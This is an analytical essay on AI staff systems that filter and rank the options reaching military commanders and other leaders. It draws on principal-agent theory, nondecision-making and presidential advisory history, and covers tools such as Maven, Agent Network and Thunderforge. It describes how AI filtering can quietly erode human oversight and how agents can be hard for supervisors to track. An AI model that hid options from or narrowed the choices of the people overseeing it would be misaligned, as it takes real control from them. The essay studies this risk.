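# AI Staff Systems as Gatekeepers of the Options Leaders See

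## How options reach a leader, and what makes a gatekeeper

Presidents, generals and chief executives seldom devise the options they choose among. Their staffs draft possible actions, discard most of them and give the leader a short list. Some of this work now runs through AI staff systems, meaning software built on AI models that drafts, summarises, ranks or filters material for a decision-maker's staff. If one such system handled every stage from first draft to decision, it might determine what a leader can choose, even though nobody had given it the right to choose. To judge how likely that is, we need to know how options move through organisations, with or without AI, and where they get lost.

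The *option set* is the set of alternatives that reach the person who decides, and the *options pipeline* is the sequence of work that produces it.

### Three routes to a decision

In a military headquarters, the commander chooses among *courses of action*, each a complete option specifying what to do, with which forces and in what order. After receiving a mission, the commander gives the staff guidance. Staff officers study the enemy and their own forces, sketch several courses of action, discard the unworkable ones, wargame the rest against a likely enemy response and compare the results. Then they brief the commander, who picks one, alters one or sends them back to work.

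Options can go missing very early in that process, without anyone rejecting them. In the U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology*, planners worried about enemy air defences first list ways to counter the threat, such as suppressing the defences with artillery or using deception to draw the enemy's attention elsewhere. Each idea can become a different course of action, so planners who list only one have already limited their options.

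The US National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy and security, works through layers of committees. In theory, options flow up and decisions flow down, according to *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, an April 2025 explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center. At the bottom, Policy Coordination Committees bring together officials of assistant-secretary rank to work on a country, region or topic, and NSC staff may chair them. The Deputies Committee, led by a deputy national security adviser, reviews what they send up. The Principals Committee, made up mostly of cabinet members and customarily chaired by the national security adviser, then finalises recommendations. The president chairs only the top level, the NSC itself.

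This arrangement gives every department with a stake a chance to weigh in. It is also meant to resolve disagreements before they reach the president. Although this is useful, it means the president may never hear about an alternative that was debated and settled among the deputies. On sensitive matters, a "small group" can stand in for the full committee, so fewer people can object.

Company practice varies more. Typically a division or finance team drafts a proposal, senior executives decide whether it merits the board's time, the chair and company secretary set the agenda, and directors receive the papers some days before they meet. A board paper often recommends a single course and covers the alternatives in a paragraph or two. The directors may therefore have to approve or reject one plan, whereas a commander would expect to compare several.

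### Four steps, and what each can lose

The same four steps occur in all three settings, though rarely as tidily as a table makes them look.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | A problem as someone has framed it, the leader's guidance, data, old plans | Draft options | Whatever the framing excludes or nobody thinks of |
| Filtering | Draft options and screening criteria | A short list | Options that fail a criterion the leader would have waived, and the reasons for dropping them |
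| Presenting | The short list and the evidence for it | The option set, in a briefing, memo or board paper, often with a recommendation | Doubts, minority views, the assumptions behind an estimate |
| Reviewing | The option set, plus whatever reviewers know from elsewhere | A decision, a refusal or a request for more work | The chance to notice that something is missing |

The NSC repeats these steps several times, because the principals work from what the deputies approve. Each time, an option can be dropped or a previously dropped one restored.

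Control over which options reach a leader often starts before filtering, because the filtering criteria usually come from earlier choices about how to describe the problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that schools, welfare agencies and employers use. Once a system has turned need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, it has already shaped which futures look realistic, and Ji concludes that the resulting range of options is no "neutral menu". The paper is about the people subject to such decisions, and its argument is philosophical, not empirical, but it also applies to a leader's staff. Scoring military plans by expected casualties and speed makes it hard for a slow diplomatic option to survive, whoever does the scoring. Ji adds that a person can face plenty of options and still have little real choice,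 so a long list is weak evidence that a staff has let through a wide range of options.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

The leader still has the right to choose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes US joint doctrine as official advice and makes the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations". But that right gives the leader less control when someone else determines the options.

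In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) facing several projects that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects would yield. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her. The agent's favourite may be a different one, and on average it gives her only $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. With $g_P(E)$ as the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff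 is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to pick for herself. In the second, only the agent knows the projects, and she approves his proposal because a blind choice could easily turn out worse. So he has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, even though she always keeps the right to overrule him. With made-up values of 0.2 for $E$ and 0.9 for $e$, she picks for herself 20% of the time and approves his choice 72% of the time. In the other 8%, neither of them knows anything, and nothing happens.

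In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader investigates for herself until the benefit of a little more investigation equals its cost, or $(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$. The benefit shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or more trustworthy. Overload raises the cost, and urgency leaves her less time to investigate. If an AI staff system makes her staff better informed, the same condition implies that she will rationally check less and therefore control less. This is an extrapolation, because Aghion and Tirole modelled people with private interests at stake, and software has no career to advance. But rubber-stamping requires only an informed proposer and an uninformed leader, and $\alpha$ can fall below 1 because a ranking formula measures something slightly different from what the leader wants.

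The model also has a stage that closely resembles staff work. Before the decision, the party without formal authority passes on a subset "of his choice" of what he has learned. If one of the possible projects would seriously harm the principal, and the agent can prove facts about it, she can protect herself by withholding approval until he rules that project out. He can still keep a better project from her.

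Political scientists had earlier approached withheld options through the study of power. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected to a method then common in studies of city politics, which located power by examining who prevailed in actual decisions. They argued that power has a second face, in which a person sustains values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up. The method misses this kind of power when it works best, because there is no decision to examine.

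Bachrach and Baratz's sharpest example comes from New Haven, Connecticut. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), the leading study of the kind they criticised, treated a citizens' commission there as weak because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. They replied that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. The same ambiguity affects staffs. If a chief of staff has blocked no options all year, the count of rejections can't show whether the chief is open to all options or the drafters learned long ago what not to write.

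Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) fairly objected that the concept confused covert control by somebody with a general bias built into an institution. The difference matters for an options pipeline because a superior can discipline an official who deliberately buries a memo, whereas a planning template with no place for a non-military option has the same effect without anyone intending it. Bachrach and Baratz themselves allowed for people who dominate without being aware of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. Any bias in an AI filter would most likely be unintended, though someone could also configure one to bury options on purpose.

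### Options that never appear

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, applies this concern to military AI in *The Triage Trap* (2026). Talbert uses the title phrase for the failure in which an option never appears before the commander, and argues that this differs from seeing an option and misjudging it. The latter is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, over contrary evidence.

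Talbert uses a targeting decision to contrast automation bias with the triage trap. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the system's recommendation too much weight and picks the wrong one. In the triage trap, the system filters out the competing hypotheses before the commander sees them and shows a single "best" target, so the commander can approve only that one. Talbert classes the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns of two friendly aircraft as automation bias because the crews had contradicting observations available and discounted them.

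The remedies differ. Training people to be sceptical of a recommendation may help them weigh the targets they can see, but it doesn't give them alternatives when they see only one. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show alternatives in some decisions, even if that slows the decisions down.

The line is probably not that clean. Research on automation bias has long covered errors of *omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as well as errors of *commission*, in which a person follows bad advice. An omission error already involves something the system failed to show.

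In a borderline case from Talbert, an AI system watching hotel surveillance feeds during a training exercise lost track of a role-player who slipped out of a side exit with head lowered and a simple disguise. The system demoted that feed and promoted others where it had more confident matches. After a sensor cue suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player from an uneven gait. By Talbert's definition, the correct match had vanished from view, but the recording was still available. If the analyst had left it unchecked because the system hadn't flagged it, a psychologist would have called that an omission error.

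Talbert again blurs the line between hidden and visible alternatives when discussing reports about Lavender, an Israeli AI-assisted targeting system. In that account, which Talbert notes is politically contested, alternatives either never reach the reviewer or, under heavy time pressure, are "present only nominally," though still visible.

Whether a failure is an omission error or a missing option depends on whose view is at issue. If the analyst at the hotel screens had failed to rewind, the analyst would have made an omission error, and the commander further up would have been missing an option because no report arrived. The cases differ in whether the reviewer has evidence within reach that something is absent. At one extreme, the alternative is on the screen but gets too little attention. Further along, it sits in an appendix or a stored recording that somebody could open. At the other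 extreme, no trace of it reaches the reviewer, who can still ask "what else did you consider?" but must rely on the pipeline for the answer.

Talbert's distinction is useful for that far end, where the leader's own vigilance helps least. Talbert does not establish how often real headquarters reach that point. The evidence is an argument with illustrations, and Talbert describes the hotel episode as showing a broader pattern "rather than offering definitive proof".

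### A test for a single gatekeeper

An *advisory channel* is a route an adviser or office can use to get an option or an objection to the leader. Having several channels is reassuring only if they can fail separately. An *independent channel* can deliver an option that another channel missed or rejected, and does not share most of that channel's errors. Two advisers who work from the same summary have two channels, but these are hardly independent. A *gatekeeper* is a person, office or system whose consent an option needs to reach the leader.

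These definitions let us test a real organisation by asking who, if anyone, could still bring an option to the leader in time if the pipeline rejected it.

Answering "by whom" means naming a person who knows about the option from somewhere other than the pipeline's output and has enough standing to raise it. The secretaries of state and defense sit on the NSC by statute, so either could raise a plan at a meeting even if the committees below had dropped it. A junior official who favours the same plan would usually need one of them to raise it. If the White House moves the matter to a small group, anyone left out of the group loses that route for that decision. In a company, the obvious candidate is a director who talks to division managers before the board papers arrive.

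Whether a system is a gatekeeper can also vary by subject within one organisation. A targeting system might be the only route by which strike targets reach a leader, yet have no bearing on whether to go to war. An option that nobody in the pipeline thought of is harder to get to a leader than a rejected one, because someone outside has to come up with it independently. A low count of rejections proves little, so an organisation could check for gatekeeping by tracing a real discarded option, or by submitting a sound but unwelcome one and seeing how far it gets.

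Time is the easiest part of the test to overlook. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report, even though they have the right to refuse it. The hotel exercise passes the first two parts, since the option existed on the recording and an analyst could retrieve it. But Talbert also describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. If rewinding the footage takes longer than that, the commander has to choose from the options the filter let through.

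## What AI tools now do in staff work

People across the US military use AI every day to draft and summarise documents. In the war with Iran, AI also helped them find targets. There is weaker evidence that AI writes the courses of action commanders choose among, and much of it comes from pilot programmes, classrooms and companies that sell AI tools.

The main American cases range from everyday use to a proposal on paper.

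| Case | Users | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial chatbots | Military and civilian personnel | Drafts and summarises documents | Everyday use |
| Maven Smart System, battlefield and targeting software | US commands and NATO allies | Flags possible targets, ranks ways to strike them | Combat use |
| Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting | Three US commands | Planned: turn intelligence into options | Launched June 2026, results not yet public |
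| Thunderforge, a planning system | US Pacific and European commands | Planned: draft, wargame and compare courses of action | Pilot |
| Campaign planning at US Forces Japan | Headquarters planners | Drafted rival descriptions of the command's mission | Live use |
| An Army brigade at Fort Polk, Louisiana | Brigade staff | Extracted tasks, drafted orders, generated questions | Training exercise |
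| An AI-assisted National Security Council | NSC staff | Would summarise past debates and generate policy options | Proposal |

### Everyday drafting on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude is not on the portal because the Pentagon would not accept the contract terms Anthropic wanted against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has cleared all three products for sensitive but unclassified data. It expects its version of ChatGPT to help with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress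 reports*).

Reports of how many people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, conflict. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. That figure almost certainly counted everyone who had used the platform at least once, because in September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been quoting an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had already put the total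 at almost 1.7 million in early July.

Half a million near-daily users is a large number, but it is weak evidence of how much staff use AI to develop options. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fill in a travel form, one of the uses Vincent lists, counts the same as a planner who asks it for three ways to reinforce an island. Much operational planning also happens on classified networks, and in September Mazol still described extending the portal's models to those networks as a future step.

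Personnel have also built about 100,000 *agents* on GenAI.mil, Harper reported. An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of steps for its user, such as running a search every morning and circulating the results. An agent like that filters a small amount of information, and a commander may never learn that it exists.

### Ranking targets with Maven

The clearest example of AI filtering in the field is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, image-recognition models pick out possible targets in drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank the assets that could strike it. In the Pentagon's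 public demonstrations, users compare those assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. They can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

For this narrow kind of decision, one program supports all four steps of the options pipeline. The measures it displays help users choose between two aircraft, but not decide whether to wait a day.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war in early 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before Maven. Harper cites a Pentagon official who said more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September.

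Maven also lets a much smaller staff do the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The smaller staff may matter as much for gatekeeping as the speed does, because a group of 20 is much less likely than a group of 2,000 to include someone who knows of a target, or a reason not to strike one, that never entered the software.

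Maven's language models may do more than rank. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. He was describing what the models can do, so it is unclear how often anyone uses them this way.

### Target options "within seconds"

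In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) launched Agent Network, which should automate more of this work. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project, and Palantir is one of its main contractors. The department promises testing and oversight during development and fielding, but the announcement contains no results.

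The department stresses that the software does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This protects what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but it may not protect real authority, because a commander who receives three options within seconds may have no practical way to find out what the agents scanned and passed over. The agents' supervisors may also struggle to find out. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

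### Thunderforge and the "36% faster" claim

As described, Thunderforge comes closest to a single AI pipeline for military plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI the work in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would draft operations plans and orders, automatically wargame courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The unit said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare* that it would also "generate multiple courses of action". Together, these functions would cover generating options, filtering them and much of presenting them.

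More than a year later, Scale AI's own staff were still fairly cautious about how far such systems had progressed. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a July paper that pitches AI agents to NATO, refers to systems "piloted today" in the US military, although it elsewhere calls them "already working" there. *Agentic Warfare*, published in June by two of the company's employees, Tadross and Jonker (2026), says the Pentagon must learn where AI adds value in planning "and where it does not". Scale AI also describes one of Thunderforge's main selling points in the future tense, saying that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. The Pentagon is keen all the same, and in May 2026 it awarded Scale AI $500 million for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the value of the previous deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed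 Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

A widely repeated figure about AI planning comes from the same company. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an eBook, promises to cut planning time by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a Breaking Defense item on the same eBook, reports that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster and their work was at least as good as that of control groups. Neither page names the organisation, gives the number of teams or explains how the testers judged quality. Until somebody publishes the test, the figure is best treated as Scale AI's own claim.

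Even at face value, the result is narrower than advertised because it covers only mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require and what limits apply, before it develops courses of action. If mission analysis took a quarter of the planning time, to pick a share for illustration, finishing it in 36% less time would shorten the whole process by 9%. The figure also doesn't show whether the teams considered more or better courses of action.

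### Other military trials

Other trials have likewise shown more about speed than about the range of options. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 exercise in which 32 officer-students in two groups developed courses of action over three days and then wargamed them with AI. They completed nine full turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. If nine is the total for both groups, as the wording suggests, each group completed four or five. Extra turns give a staff more chances to discover that a plan fails, so the software helped the officers test options they already had.

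An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College compared AI-aided mission analysis with a human staff's, according to another article in Small Wars Journal. The experimenters reported that the AI-aided analysis was more efficient and produced good written products, but needed human oversight. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI tools produced plans faster in Air Force trials, though people still had to check that the plans were viable. One of these experiments used unclassified approximations of the real networks and data, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

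The Army is also testing COA-GPT, a tool made specifically for courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes it as a research testbed. Soldiers take part in regular experiments, and leaders can mark up a shared map to show the software what they want.

### A brigade that wrote its own courses of action

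In a training exercise at Fort Polk, the 3rd Brigade of the Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI at almost every stage of planning except writing courses of action. Three captains on the brigade's staff described the exercise for West Point's Modern War Institute.

When orders arrived from division headquarters, an AI tool extracted the stated and implied tasks, the constraints and the deadlines. The brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool produced a structured draft of the mission analysis. The lead plans officer then talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Within another half hour, AI had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. Its executive officer also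 used AI to generate pointed questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

But the plans officer never asked AI for courses of action. He worked them out by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The captains argue that this stage takes tactical imagination, an understanding of the terrain and the enemy, and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. Their second reason is about responsibility. Under Army doctrine, the commander frames the problem and accepts risk, while the staff does the supporting work. The captains want to limit AI to that supporting work because officers are commissioned to bear command responsibility. This second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

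The captains count comparing options among the staff's supporting tasks, so their rule seems to allow AI to rank courses of action that people had written. AI had also drawn up the list of constraints at the start. If it had included a false constraint that nobody noticed, the officers would have made their plans fit it.

The staff caught errors in the AI's output, including wrong unit designations, control measures that were not in the original order, and time-and-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit this to section chiefs who refused to treat AI output as validated. But the captains could report only the errors that somebody caught, and they were assessing their own work without a second brigade for comparison. Their rule about courses of action also depended on discipline. They want units to write such limits into standing procedures before facing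 the pressure of real operations.

### Coherent plans that hid a choice

Planners at US Forces Japan used AI earlier in the process, to help define what their headquarters was for. Denzel (2026), who was one of them, describes how they used language models for campaign planning in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. This was live work, mostly on classified networks. Denzel stresses that nobody ran it as an experiment, though people sometimes cite it as a trial.

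The headquarters combines military readiness with managing an alliance, carrying out policy and conducting diplomacy. When the planners used AI to define its roles and missions, the resulting frameworks grouped the tasks neatly and explained them plausibly. But each framework failed in some respect, usually because it put one of the command's roles below another.

Denzel worries about giving the commander a framework like that as a finished product. Suppose a training exercise would improve readiness but upset the Japanese government. Someone has to decide which matters more. If the AI generates a plan that weights both objectives equally, the commander can approve it without realising there was a choice to make. Denzel has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

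The planners in Japan did notice the problem, helped by AI drafts that took little effort to produce. They generated several frameworks, looked at where each one failed and concluded that no single framework fitted. They then recommended that the commander accept three distinct roles, each with its own missions. If they had generated only one draft, the same kind of software could easily have hidden the conflict. Denzel wants staffs to routinely generate several frameworks with AI and show commanders where each one fails.

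His article is one participant's account, and it includes no comparison team that worked without AI. Staffs also wrote balanced, evasive plans long before language models existed, as he acknowledges, but AI has made those plans much easier to produce.

### Civilian government and companies

The idea of using AI to generate options for the National Security Council goes back at least to the presidential transition of 2024–25. In CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias proposed giving a language model the council's decision memos and summaries of conclusions, along with new intelligence estimates. The model would summarise past debates, draft questions for departments and help generate "a menu of policy options", while experts would still do the analysis.

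This would bring AI into the committee levels where many options already disappear. A model with access to old memos might recover some of them, such as an alternative that the deputies dropped years ago and no current official remembers. But a summary of conclusions mainly records what a meeting agreed, so an option that was rejected early may have left little for the model to find.

Jensen has also proposed AI-agent staffs for military headquarters in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, written with Matthew Strohmeyer. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, so both the funder and the co-author had a stake in the idea.

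Ministers may first encounter AI in summaries of their papers. The British government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, a tool civil servants could use to summarise documents and draft briefings. If the tool's summary of a forty-page paper omits one of its four options, the minister may never learn of that option.

Company executives can use the same general-purpose models for board papers, but the corporate uses people describe are often more routine. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that agents were drafting code, clearing support queues and doing back-office work in finance and healthcare. He didn't mention strategy, but he is only one observer. A survey on whether executives use AI for strategy would help only if it also asked what they use it for, because a finance director who has a chatbot tidy the prose of a board paper and one who has it come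 up with the options could both answer yes.

### How often AI supplies the options

The US military now commonly uses AI for drafting, and AI ranking is an established part of at least one kind of decision, how to strike a target. AI also presents the options for that decision, since officers see the targets and the ranked assets on the same screen. It is much less clear whether AI regularly writes the courses of action that reach a commander. Batir's remarks and Denzel's account suggest that it sometimes contributes to them, and the trials show that the tools exist.

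These accounts report numbers of users, targets, turns and hours. None reports how many options a model drafted, how many it ranked too low for anyone to see, or how many of those a person put back, so none supports a percentage for any of the three.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that public discussion of military decision-support systems relied on "mostly vague notions" of how militaries might apply them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concluded that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. The figure from Iran includes only targets that US forces hit, so it leaves out whatever the software ranked too low to be noticed and anything else a commander might have done that day.

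## How presidents' staffs opened and closed rival channels

When an AI system ranks an option too low for anyone to see, outsiders rarely find out. Presidents' staffs have left a much fuller record. Memos, secret tapes, memoirs and official inquiries show who could reach an American president about a particular decision and whom the staff kept out. In many of these cases one office controlled the options, and in others a president deliberately kept rival channels open. Comparing them is not a controlled experiment, because presidents and crises differ and a poor process sometimes ends well.

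### Roosevelt's rivals and Eisenhower's "splits"

Franklin Roosevelt gave several advisers overlapping jobs and let each come to him directly. Wilt's student paper, *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (2021), describes this arrangement as a wheel, with Roosevelt at the hub settling fights between the advisers around him. If one adviser left out an option, a rival had good reason to bring it up.

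But only Roosevelt could see the whole picture. His intimates all remembered how much he enjoyed mystifying even his closest lieutenants, according to *Presidential Advisers*, an encyclopedia article. He also did not tell his vice president, Harry Truman, about the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. Congress created the NSC in 1947 partly to make presidential decisions less insular, writes Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the council's paper flow under Barack Obama.

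Dwight Eisenhower, a career general, wanted a more orderly system. In 1953 his aide Robert Cutler set up a Planning Board, where department officials met weekly to prepare papers for the National Security Council. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, explains that the board looked for agreement first. Where it found none, its papers laid out the rival positions as "policy splits", and any member could insert his department's objection in his own words. Eisenhower attended the weekly council meetings himself, so a department that lost the argument on the board could still get its option to him.

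Cutler chaired the board but saw his job as presenting other people's views. He became the model for the *honest broker*, an official who runs the advisory process fairly and does not push their own option.

Near the end of Eisenhower's presidency, a Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson, a Democrat, attacked the system as slow, cumbersome and prone to "lowest common denominator" recommendations. Officials could put their disagreements in writing, but that right does little if they don't use it. The board also had to find common ground, and a department may well prefer vague wording it can accept to a dispute it expects to lose.

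Later researchers have judged Eisenhower more favorably. In 1954 he decided against sending US ground troops to Vietnam after hearing advisers with different responsibilities argue in front of him. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, contrasts this with Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in 1965. Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion", according to a memo by John McCone, his CIA director. Burke, who co-wrote the study behind this comparison, also cites two broader studies, covering nineteen and ten cases. In both, the decisions with the fewest symptoms of defective decision-making came from Eisenhower's presidency.

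Eisenhower's staff system could help only with matters that passed through it. Very few people knew about the U-2, a high-altitude plane that spied on the Soviet Union. According to Wilt, Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell of the CIA ran the flights without consulting most other advisers, and the NSC as a body learned of them only after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. The planners had assumed that no pilot would survive a crash, but this pilot did, which exposed the administration's cover story and helped wreck a summit in Paris two weeks later.

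### One president and two Cuban crises

John F. Kennedy found Eisenhower's system too bureaucratic, so he quickly abolished the Planning Board and made decisions in small, informal meetings. In April 1961 he approved a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Dulles and Bissell were in charge of the plan and were also the main judges of whether it would work. Kennedy's circle relied largely on what exiles told them and on a selective reading of the intelligence, according to CNM's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*, a college textbook chapter. They expected Cubans to welcome the invaders as liberators, but none did, and Cuba quickly defeated the force.

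Even if the Planning Board had still existed, it might never have seen the operation, and sceptical departments would then have had no chance to write down their objections there. The CIA had begun planning the operation under Eisenhower, with the same secrecy that kept the U-2 away from the NSC.

When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy gathered a group of advisers called the Executive Committee, or ExCom. They argued for days over whether to bomb the missile sites or blockade the island. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviets withdrew the missiles.

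The political scientist Alexander George had two of his students compare Kennedy's handling of the two crises. They judged it by a psychologist's principles for leading a problem-solving group, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution after the group has found one. Kennedy violated most of the principles in 1961 and followed them in 1962, according to the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972).

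This is about as close as the history comes to a controlled comparison, since the president and many of the advisers were the same. But the difference in process may not explain the difference in results, because by then Kennedy had eighteen more months of experience and good reason to distrust confident advice from the CIA.

ExCom was also of little use for ordinary business. In April 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told him it had not worked for forward planning except during one extraordinary week of the crisis. Bundy also did not act as an honest broker. Burke writes that the tapes show him mostly arguing for his own views when he could have been testing assumptions or drawing out advisers who had said little.

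After the Bay of Pigs, the White House built the Situation Room, where Bundy's staff received cables directly instead of depending on what the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA chose to forward. This gave the president a way around departments that withheld information. Bundy's office also gained power as a gatekeeper, because the State Department now needed White House clearance for important outgoing cables.

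### Multiple advocacy

The students' work was background for a paper in which George (1972) turned such cases into a theory of how presidents should take advice. In his design, which he called *multiple advocacy*, advisers with comparable resources argue for rival options in front of the leader. George assumed that departments would fight over policy. He wanted the president to have someone manage the debate so that it covered the serious options, rather than suppress the fights or let the departments bargain freely.

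George thought this would work only under three conditions:

- No adviser has a large disadvantage in resources, which include information, analysts, debating skill and the president's trust.
- The president takes part, and regulates the debate.
- There is enough time for real argument.

The condition about resources explains why a single dissenter is not enough. After Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, the White House reportedly banished him from its inner councils for some months, until he agreed to "get back on the team". A devil's advocate, appointed to argue against the majority, has a similar weakness, because colleagues can listen politely and carry on as before.

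Some experimental evidence supports the condition about time. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe a 1993 study in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but the researchers told one of them to hurry. Feeling rushed led that group to come up with fewer alternatives and give less thought to the consequences.

George also identified nine ways in which the process can malfunction:

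1. The president and the advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond.
2. The advisers debate in front of the president, but their disagreement doesn't cover the full range of options.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. The advisers settle their disagreements without the president's knowledge and present a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisers privately agree that the president must face a difficult decision, but nobody is willing to raise it.
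6. The president depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only the supporters of a plan have examined its key assumptions.
8. An adviser objects to the president's preferred option, and the president doesn't have anyone qualified look into the objection.
9. The advisers' consensus impresses the president, who doesn't find out how firm it is or how they reached it.

The Bay of Pigs fits the seventh and ninth descriptions. Johnson's 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic fits the sixth, as Washington deliberately looked for another source of information only after deciding to intervene. In most of the nine situations described, the president may have no sign that anything is missing.

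George drew the list from decisions about military commitment, intervention and escalation, and he admitted that this was a narrow base. He also recognised that debate cannot make up for poor information. Eisenhower's advisers argued vigorously over Indochina in 1954, but George judged that none of them had an adequate analysis to support their arguments.

### Why the manager should not also be an adviser

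George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage this process as its "custodian". Burke lists six tasks that George gave the custodian:

- balance the resources of the different advisers;
- strengthen the weaker advocates;
- bring in new people to argue for unpopular options;
- set up extra channels of information;
- arrange independent evaluations of plans and their premises;
- watch for malfunctions and correct them.

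George thought the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. Each job would give the custodian a stake in the outcome. A custodian with a favourite option has a reason to let the other options go into the meeting badly prepared, and one who runs an operation has a reason to report that it is going well.

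Burke notes that every national security adviser since Eisenhower's time has advocated policies in some form, and that none, even under Eisenhower, took on all six tasks. Brent Scowcroft, who held the post under Gerald Ford and George H.W. Bush, thought an honest broker could give the president his own views as long as he didn't put his colleagues' views at a disadvantage. His colleagues had to trust him to do this. Pfiffner points out that staff who doubt that the broker is passing on their views will find back channels to the president.

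### Destler's objections

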